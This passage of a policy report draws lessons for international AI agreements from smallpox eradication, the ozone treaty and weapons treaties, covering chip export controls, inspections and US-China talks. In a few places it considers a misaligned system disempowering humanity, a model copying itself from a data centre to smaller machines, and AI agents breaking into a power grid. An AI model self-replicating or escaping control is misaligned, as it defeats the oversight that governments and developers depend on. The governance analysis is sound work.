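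WHO offered to pay $350,000 for a search of southern Somalia, and the health minister demanded $2 million. The search didn't begin until March 1977, when searchers found smallpox throughout the south. More than 3,000 people caught the disease that year, and the last of them fell ill on 26 October. WHO spent $6.1 million in Somalia between 1977 and 1979, although some of that paid for checks that the disease was gone.

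WHO couldn't force any country to act against smallpox. Its staff lobbied health ministers and heads of state, and offered vaccine, vehicles, experts and cash. Between 1967 and 1979, outside donors spent $98 million on the eradication programme, and the infected countries spent about $200 million. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that free riding should not have been an obstacle, since every country wanted to be rid of the disease. The problem was that some countries couldn't eliminate it without help. Even so, donors were slow to pay for the programme, though its benefits were worth more than 400 times its cost.

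Donors had a selfish reason to pay for eliminating the disease in the last infected countries. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* summarises another of Barrett's arguments, that the last infected country considers only its own benefit from eliminating the disease, though the whole world benefits. The United States, the largest donor, now saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days.

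The smallpox campaign could survive failures because they were reversible. Refugees brought the disease back to Bangladesh in 1972, and travellers from South Africa started an epidemic in Botswana, but health workers eliminated it from both countries again. One holdout could delay eradication for years without making it impossible. WHO also required more than a government's word that smallpox was gone. International commissions visited 63 countries, each at least two years after its last known case, and WHO's assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980.

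Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts and no long-term carriers, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave long-lasting protection.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points out that CFC emissions do the same damage wherever they occur. A holdout therefore harms everyone in proportion to its emissions. The main danger to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, was that a large country would stay out and production would move there.

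The Montreal Protocol dealt with holdouts by banning trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. According to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), members never had to use the ban because the threat was enough. Since 1990, a fund has also paid poorer countries' costs of complying. Rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. Poorer countries got more time but had to reach the same final limits.

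India planned to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed in 1992, when the protocol's fund had promised to help with its costs and its potential export market was shrinking because members could not trade with it. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 member states, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

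Joining the Montreal Protocol didn't guarantee compliance. Members had agreed to end almost all CFC production by 2010. But in 2018 American government scientists reported that global CFC-11 emissions from 2014 to 2016 were 25 percent, or over 13,000 tonnes a year, above the 2002 to 2012 average. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* attributes at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

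Researchers traced the source using measurements from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, along with weather data that showed where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Nobody has firmly located the rest of the increase, partly because few other industrial regions have such stations nearby.

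Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the old level. The timing suggests that exposure, and the pressure it put on Chinese authorities to act against illegal producers, worked quickly. Detection took much longer, since emissions had started rising around 2013.

The ozone layer could withstand this delay. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for five years would total 65,000 tonnes, only somewhat more than the whole world emitted in 2019. A longer violation would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but there was no threshold at which one more illegal factory would have ruined the layer.

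### Why threats worked where appeals failed

Governments can't force another sovereign state to join a treaty, so Barrett looks for treaties that states will join and obey out of self-interest. Appeals don't change a state's interests. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their own emissions by that much, and none did. Global emissions rose by 32 percent through 2004.

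Suppose there are 100 countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 10 units but brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all of them cut, each gains 290. But each country would gain 7 more if it alone didn't cut, and appealing to it to cut doesn't change that incentive.

Now suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.2 to each, and treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. If 40 countries have joined, an outsider loses trade worth 8 by staying out. Joining would cost it 7 plus its trade with the 59 other outsiders, worth 11.8, for a total of 18.8, so it stays out. If 80 have joined, staying out costs 16 and joining costs 10.8, so it joins. Once there are 68 members, every remaining outsider has a reason to join.

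Getting to 68 is difficult because the first members lose most of their trade. A minimum-participation clause solves this by delaying the treaty's start until enough countries have ratified it, so a country can sign early without bearing the costs alone. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986.

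A minimum-participation clause achieves much less without a penalty for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had such a clause, but Barrett finds that it did little to change behaviour. After the United States stayed out, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Russia had already received more emission rights than it needed. The clause helped these countries bargain, because the others needed them for the treaty to take effect.

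The penalty also has to come from somebody other than the offender. Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could insist on a looser limit for that period or miss it again. The World Trade Organization (WTO) instead lets the injured country retaliate. When the United States kept steel tariffs that broke WTO rules, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus, and President Bush dropped the steel tariffs in December 2003.

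Barrett doesn't think trade threats work everywhere. Harsher penalties are less believable because they usually also hurt the countries that impose them, and an outsider that considers the treaty unfair may respond with a trade war. In the ozone case, the threat of a trade ban was believable because members wanted to impose it anyway, to stop CFC production from moving to outsiders. Countries that expect strict enforcement may also agree only to weak limits.

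Banks have put similar pressure on countries with weak rules against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, can't fine anyone, but in June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and Panama. Banks elsewhere then had reason to check customers from those places more closely or refuse their business, and governments that needed the international banking system changed their laws. By October 2006 the task force had removed every name from the list, including later additions. The threat is weaker against countries already largely cut off from that system, such as North Korea, which has spent years on the task force's later blacklist. A country can also change its laws without enforcing them.

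### Nuclear weapons

Each new nuclear-armed state makes war more dangerous for everyone and may lead its neighbours to arm themselves too. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

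Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare the nuclear material that a country declares with what they find. In 1992 they found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The method is much less useful for sites that a government doesn't declare. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was inspected regularly, but inspectors uncovered its secret weapons programme only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency has since asked members to accept broader inspections, but not all have.

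Exporters provide another check. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on sales of nuclear technology. These conditions made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but they didn't stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

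Sanctions and negotiations have had mixed results. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and secret talks. North Korea built a bomb despite sanctions and negotiations. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Enforcement by a few powerful states can therefore lead to war, which critics of AI deterrence also fear.

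The nuclear non-proliferation regime has survived its holdouts mainly because most states don't want to copy them. A bomb takes years to build and invites sanctions, and many of the countries that could build one already have American protection. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Other states can also deter a holdout from using its weapons, and a country that acquires a bomb doesn't automatically give one to anyone else.

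No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't show that the remaining danger is small. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one.

### Biological weapons

A single state with a contagious biological weapon could start a pandemic, so tolerating even one holdout is risky. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

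The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the ban from the start. It expanded its weapons programme in the 1970s, partly through Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on infected meat.

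Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but couldn't prove it. They learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed to visit each other's laboratories. The visits broke down within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw Russia's main military sites.

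Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspection is difficult because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock before inspectors arrive.

The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox. After the disease was eradicated, other countries stopped vaccinating against it. Their cooperation left their people more vulnerable and so made a secret stock more valuable as a weapon. The treaty survived because the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war, but the other members had done nothing to ensure that.

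| | Smallpox | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one holdout could do | Reinfect other countries | Add harm in proportion to its emissions | Threaten war and encourage neighbours to arm | Start a pandemic |
| How others found holdouts | House-to-house searches, rewards, independent checks | Air samples | Inspections, intelligence, test explosions | Defectors |
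| What others did | Paid for vaccine and staff, applied pressure | Threatened trade, paid costs, exposed illegal emissions | Export controls, sanctions, negotiations, force | Little until the programme's exposure |
| How much non-compliance the regime could bear | None at the end, but failures were reversible | Some, for several years | A few armed states, with lasting risk | Large-scale cheating, as long as nobody used the weapons |
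| How long it took | 18 years from first vote to last case | 23 years to the agreed end of CFC production | Ongoing since 1968 | 17 years before Russia admitted the programme |

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Blomquist and colleagues look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons about governing AI. Whether a precedent applies depends on how easily others can find a holdout, whether they control something it needs, how much harm one failure does, how quickly the danger spreads, and how much a holdout gains.

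The data centres used for large training runs are about as hard to hide as nuclear facilities, but an outsider who finds one can't tell from its power use what kind of model it is training. Finding someone who runs a copied model on a few rented machines is harder, more like finding a small weapons laboratory. Inspections could therefore help with new frontier developers but would miss many users of open-weight models.

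The smallpox campaign also suggests that inspectors shouldn't rely on self-reports from companies and governments. Indian supervisors reported nearly double their true coverage, and Somali officials hid an epidemic because admitting it would embarrass them. An AI company that expects to be the only one punished for disclosing an incident has a similar reason to keep quiet. Rewards for people who report problems and independent checks on companies' claims would probably carry over well to AI.

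Chips are the best equivalent of traded CFCs or nuclear equipment, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. But the Montreal Protocol on ozone offered India trade and money if it joined. The United States has mostly used chip controls to keep China behind, and hasn't offered it reliable access to chips in return for accepting safety rules. Such an offer would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, though China might not trust it, and chips supplied under the deal would be hard to take back if China later broke the rules.

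Such leverage also weakens as outsiders find alternatives, such as the Chinese-made chips that MiniMax uses. It is even less effective against models that already exist. Smallpox disappeared once the virus had nobody left to infect, but a copy of a model can sit unused on a disk for years and still work.

Whether a regime can tolerate an AI holdout depends on the harm. If each careless developer adds some cyberattacks that defenders can repair, the regime can tolerate a few holdouts, as the ozone regime did. If one misaligned system could permanently disempower humanity, AI would be more dangerous than anything the four earlier regimes handled. Smallpox eradication came closest to needing every country, but the campaign could fail in one country and try again. No earlier regime has had to prevent every failure from the first day, across many states that wanted to do what it banned.

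All four precedents are weaker guides for AI because AI develops faster. A five-year delay in noticing illegal CFCs did limited damage. Follower developers are about six months behind the AI frontier, so a five-year delay would be ten times as long as the leaders' head start. Governments would need to agree on monitoring and penalties before a dangerous capability appeared, and be able to update the rules without a new negotiation each time. The ozone treaty is somewhat encouraging because its members had adjusted or amended it seven times by 1998.

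The hardest difference to overcome may be how much a country or company could gain by defecting. No government wanted a smallpox epidemic, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. Advanced AI could bring profit and military power, so a state may want it as much as some states have wanted nuclear weapons, and companies have commercial reasons to build it even without a state's encouragement. In that respect it resembles fossil fuels, where Barrett found that appeals and weak penalties achieved very little.

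Safety methods that sacrifice less performance would reduce the gain from defecting. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to develop and sell the replacements, and the ozone treaty opened new markets for them as it closed the old ones. An AI agreement would be easier to sustain if the leading developers could similarly switch to systems that were safer and about as useful. If safety still reduces performance, each country that complies will make defection more profitable for the remaining holdouts.

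## How many countries and companies an agreement would have to bind

The Montreal Protocol couldn't take effect until enough countries had ratified it. An AI agreement could have a similar rule, but its drafters would first have to decide which countries and companies it needs.

Those actors form the sufficient coalition. To define it exactly, keep uᵢ and cᵢ from the earlier formula, and let vᵢ be the lower chance that actor i deploys a catastrophic system even after correction. If correction reaches a set of actors S and failures are independent, the total risk is

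P(S) = 1 − ∏(1 − vᵢcᵢ) × ∏(1 − uᵢcᵢ),

where the product with vᵢ covers the actors in S and the product with uᵢ covers everyone else. S is a sufficient coalition if P(S) is below a stated level and no set with fewer actors achieves this. There may be several such sets, or none if correcting everybody would still leave too much risk.

Not every actor in S has to sign the agreement. Members can lower an outsider's u without its consent by refusing to sell it chips, so a treaty with few signatories can correct many actors.

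Four things determine how large S has to be:

- The capability at which one system could cause a catastrophe. If existing models already have it, S has to include the people who run them.
- The resources needed to reach that capability, mainly computing power. The more it takes, the fewer actors can afford it.
- How fast those resources fall. This determines how long the list of actors stays short.
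- How well others can contain an outsider's system. If they can do so reliably, the outsider need not be in S.

### A giant data centre or a rented server

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold in California's law. At the speed assumed earlier, training it would take about 320,000 H100 chips three months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips alone would cost around $10 billion. At the end of 2025, each of the five American developers had more computing power than this, as did Chinese companies combined. A few cloud companies could also train such a model. The American and Chinese governments have authority over most of these companies, so an agreement between the two might be enough for several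 years.

Suppose the danger comes from a published model that runs on 64 rented chips, the number Mozilla recommends for Kimi K3. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents could be divided into more than 300,000 groups of that size. If 49 of the 50 countries hosting them checked their customers, a determined attacker could still rent chips in the fiftieth. An agreement would have to bind either every company able to publish such a model, to prevent its release, or every country that hosts enough chips to run it, to control its use afterwards.

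Containment could do more in this second situation. If 10,000 people could each cause a catastrophe and each had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.5 percent a year. Defences that stopped nine in ten attacks would lower it to 1 percent, without anybody having to identify the 10,000.

Loss of control of a new and very capable system is more likely than misuse to start in a giant data centre, since misuse may need only a rented server. The system could still spread to smaller machines if it copied itself.

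### Four possible agreements

The smallest agreement would bind only a few companies. Amodei supports one like this among frontier companies in democratic countries. These companies could start soon, and they know more than any government about how their models fail. But the agreement wouldn't bind Moonshot or the other Chinese developers close behind them.

The American and Chinese governments could instead make a deal and let others join later. Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't restrain anyone else, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

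Epoch AI's index is roughly consistent with the longer estimate. In September 2026 the best model from any other country was 20 points behind the frontier, which had risen 12.5 points in the previous 13 months. At that rate, the gap was worth about 21 months of progress. However, Scher and colleagues say it's unclear how much longer it would take to go from matching today's models to building a catastrophic one.

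They propose a draft treaty meant to include every country, with the United States and China forming its first executive council. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would prevent new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

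Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K3 needs more than 16 chips, so the limit would also bring private copies of it under monitoring, but not copies of smaller models.

Members would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. They think banning the research is better than monitoring home computers, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

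Such a treaty would give governments information about researchers and computing that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence threatens a worse concentration of power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Their reply depends on the case that superintelligence is near and that nothing milder would prevent it. They also concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a worldwide moratorium, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

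Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a less restrictive arrangement in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or projects. To qualify, a country would have to oversee its own AI industry to an international standard. Certified countries could refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised hardware to those countries. Certification could require countries to apply these trade measures, so that no certified country profited by trading with uncertified ones.

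Certification would be easier to use against small countries that host data centres and depend on trade than against the United States or China, because banning trade with either of those two would hurt everyone else too. Customs officers also can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a phone, and free downloads don't pass through customs. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it wouldn't bind armed forces.

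| Agreement | Whom it binds | Threshold | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry agreement | Frontier companies in democracies | A limit on the rate of progress | Outside evaluators working in each company | Loss of trust, and rivals speeding up |
| US-China deal | Two governments and their companies | Not yet agreed | Intelligence agencies, and inspections if both accept them | The other country resumes |
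| Draft treaty | Eventually every country | 10²⁴ FLOP banned, 10²² monitored, 16 chips | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption of projects |
| Certification | Governments that want to trade | An international standard of oversight | Review of each country's system | Import bans and loss of hardware |

### How far chip controls extend a coalition

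American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies found two ways around the controls.

Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes an American indictment that accuses smugglers of using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines. The real servers could then go to China while the dummies stayed behind.

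The other was renting chips in foreign data centres. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. If he is right, the companies could have rented the chips or smuggled them.

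On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against both remote access to chips and chip smuggling. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks smuggling is more likely.

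Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that the rule covers intermediaries who train models for restricted companies. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to judge whether the rule works.

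Even full compliance would leave Chinese developers with access to considerable computing power. A company renting slightly less than the limit could perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount the draft treaty would ban, in about 39 days, and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. If the Institute for Progress is right, ending all foreign rental would still leave China with about three quarters of its computing power.

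Enforcement also depends on American officials who disagree with each other. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused the commerce secretary of resisting tougher controls. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau that issues them.

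Chip controls do little about published weights or small models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Companies that host large models are one possible chokepoint, but users don't need them to run a model small enough for a single computer.

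### What inspectors can and cannot check

Inspectors are most useful for large, declared sites. They can compare chip sales with what they find, and interview staff about what a site does. Power use can help them find undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one.

They hope that devices built into chips will eventually do more of this work. In 2025 they said that methods for checking chips remotely were at an early stage, and warned that an owner could avoid some of them by not updating the chips' software. With the technology available then, inspectors had to know where a chip was to verify how anyone was using it.

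Even a small share of missed chips can therefore be enough for a large training run. If inspectors found 99 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If they found 99.9 percent, the remaining 20,000 would need about five months. But those 20,000 could exceed the draft treaty's much stricter limit of 10²⁴ in less than two days, so enforcing that limit would require a much more complete count of chips.

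The hairdryer case suggests that labels and paperwork aren't enough for such a count. Inspectors would also have to test some machines to see whether they contain working chips. Whistleblowers might reveal a secret project that inspectors had missed, though those in a military programme would take serious personal risks.

A small team with few chips could also find a more efficient training method and keep it secret from inspectors. The draft treaty would let inspectors examine medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, but they would catch the team only once it used the method in a monitored facility. Inspectors can't find every idle copy of a model's weights either.

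Finding a violation doesn't stop it, either. A country could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips to train a dangerous model before others agreed on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would give others longer to respond, perhaps a decade or more. They decided against this because it would also end many safe uses of AI.

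### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China haven't agreed to limit AI development, but after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would start a dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported that Bessent particularly wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments have reason to want this even while they compete.

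Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September that the two countries had held the first session of their AI talks. At their summit that week, the two countries' leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who wants to know what counts as an incident and who will respond on each side.

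A working channel between the US and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government could use it to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. The two governments would still have to stop the agents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

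The new understanding may be less firm than Bessent suggested. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting missiles is far easier for a foreign observer than learning whether an officer considered a machine's advice or just approved it. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it wouldn't restrict which models either country trains.

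Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start. Neither government appears to have announced results from a separate November session of the dialogue. The leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

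Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump's general opposition to what he calls "globalist regulation" supports that forecast. But in May the two governments had agreed only to start talking, and by November their leaders were at least discussing limits. Bessent had also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Shared tests would help any later agreement, because both sides would need to recognise the same dangerous capability.

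Countries outside both camps have mostly had to respond to American and Chinese decisions. The November rule regulates data centres in Singapore and Brazil whether or not their governments agree, and it threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help inspectors.

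Many of these countries have their own AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines rules for civilian AI in places with some influence but less power than the United States or China. It leaves out defence and national security because rules there are often unpublished, and researchers can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. Exemptions for these fields recur in its sample. A treaty that relied on existing national laws would therefore have gaps in its coverage of defence and national security in many countries.

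Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join an agreement led by the United States and China. Those two countries have the influence to press others, and could offer members security and access to computing power. But their current policies might make other states reluctant. According to Roytburg, China is courting other countries with open-source AI, which they can keep whether or not they join an agreement. Trump said in November that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, the United States would have less computing power to offer, and other states would have more reason to build their own.

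### When enough coverage stops being enough

An agreement that covers every dangerous developer today may miss some in a few years. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to train a model as capable as the earlier 10²⁷ FLOP model in three months, as training becomes more efficient. The costs assume 2025 prices and would fall faster if chips got cheaper.

| Years from now | Compute needed falls threefold a year | Compute needed falls sixfold a year |
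|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 chips, $10 billion | 320,000 chips, $10 billion |
| 2 | 36,000 chips, $1.1 billion | 8,900 chips, $280 million |
| 4 | 4,000 chips, $120 million | 250 chips, $8 million |
| 6 | 440 chips, $14 million | 7 chips, $200,000 |

At the slower rate, the requirement falls below the November rule's limit of about 750 H100s after five and a half years and below the draft treaty's 16-chip limit after nine. At the faster rate, it falls below the first limit after about three and a half years and the second after about five and a half. By then, a danger that once required a giant data centre requires only a rented server, and an agreement between two governments no longer covers most of the people who could cause it.

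The dangerous capability may also arrive earlier than the agreement's drafters expect. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe or largely automate AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as which models they train. They wrote this in 2025, before AI models broke into several organisations and Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A treaty negotiated now might need to control how people run models from the start.

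An agreement could extend its coverage over time in several ways. Its compute threshold could fall every year unless members voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would make the rules stricter instead of letting them lapse. Regulators could also test models trained below the threshold and apply the rules to any that turned out to be dangerous. Members could invite the next most capable country to join before it caught up, when it would have less to give up.

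Scher and colleagues want only a few states on the executive council, because a small group can change the rules quickly. Smaller states might resist rules they had no part in setting, particularly if the council could keep lowering the number of chips they may own. The council could expand, but each new member with a veto would slow later rule changes.

Efficiency sometimes improves suddenly. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. An annual review could come too late after another jump like that, so somebody would need the authority to lower the limits at once.
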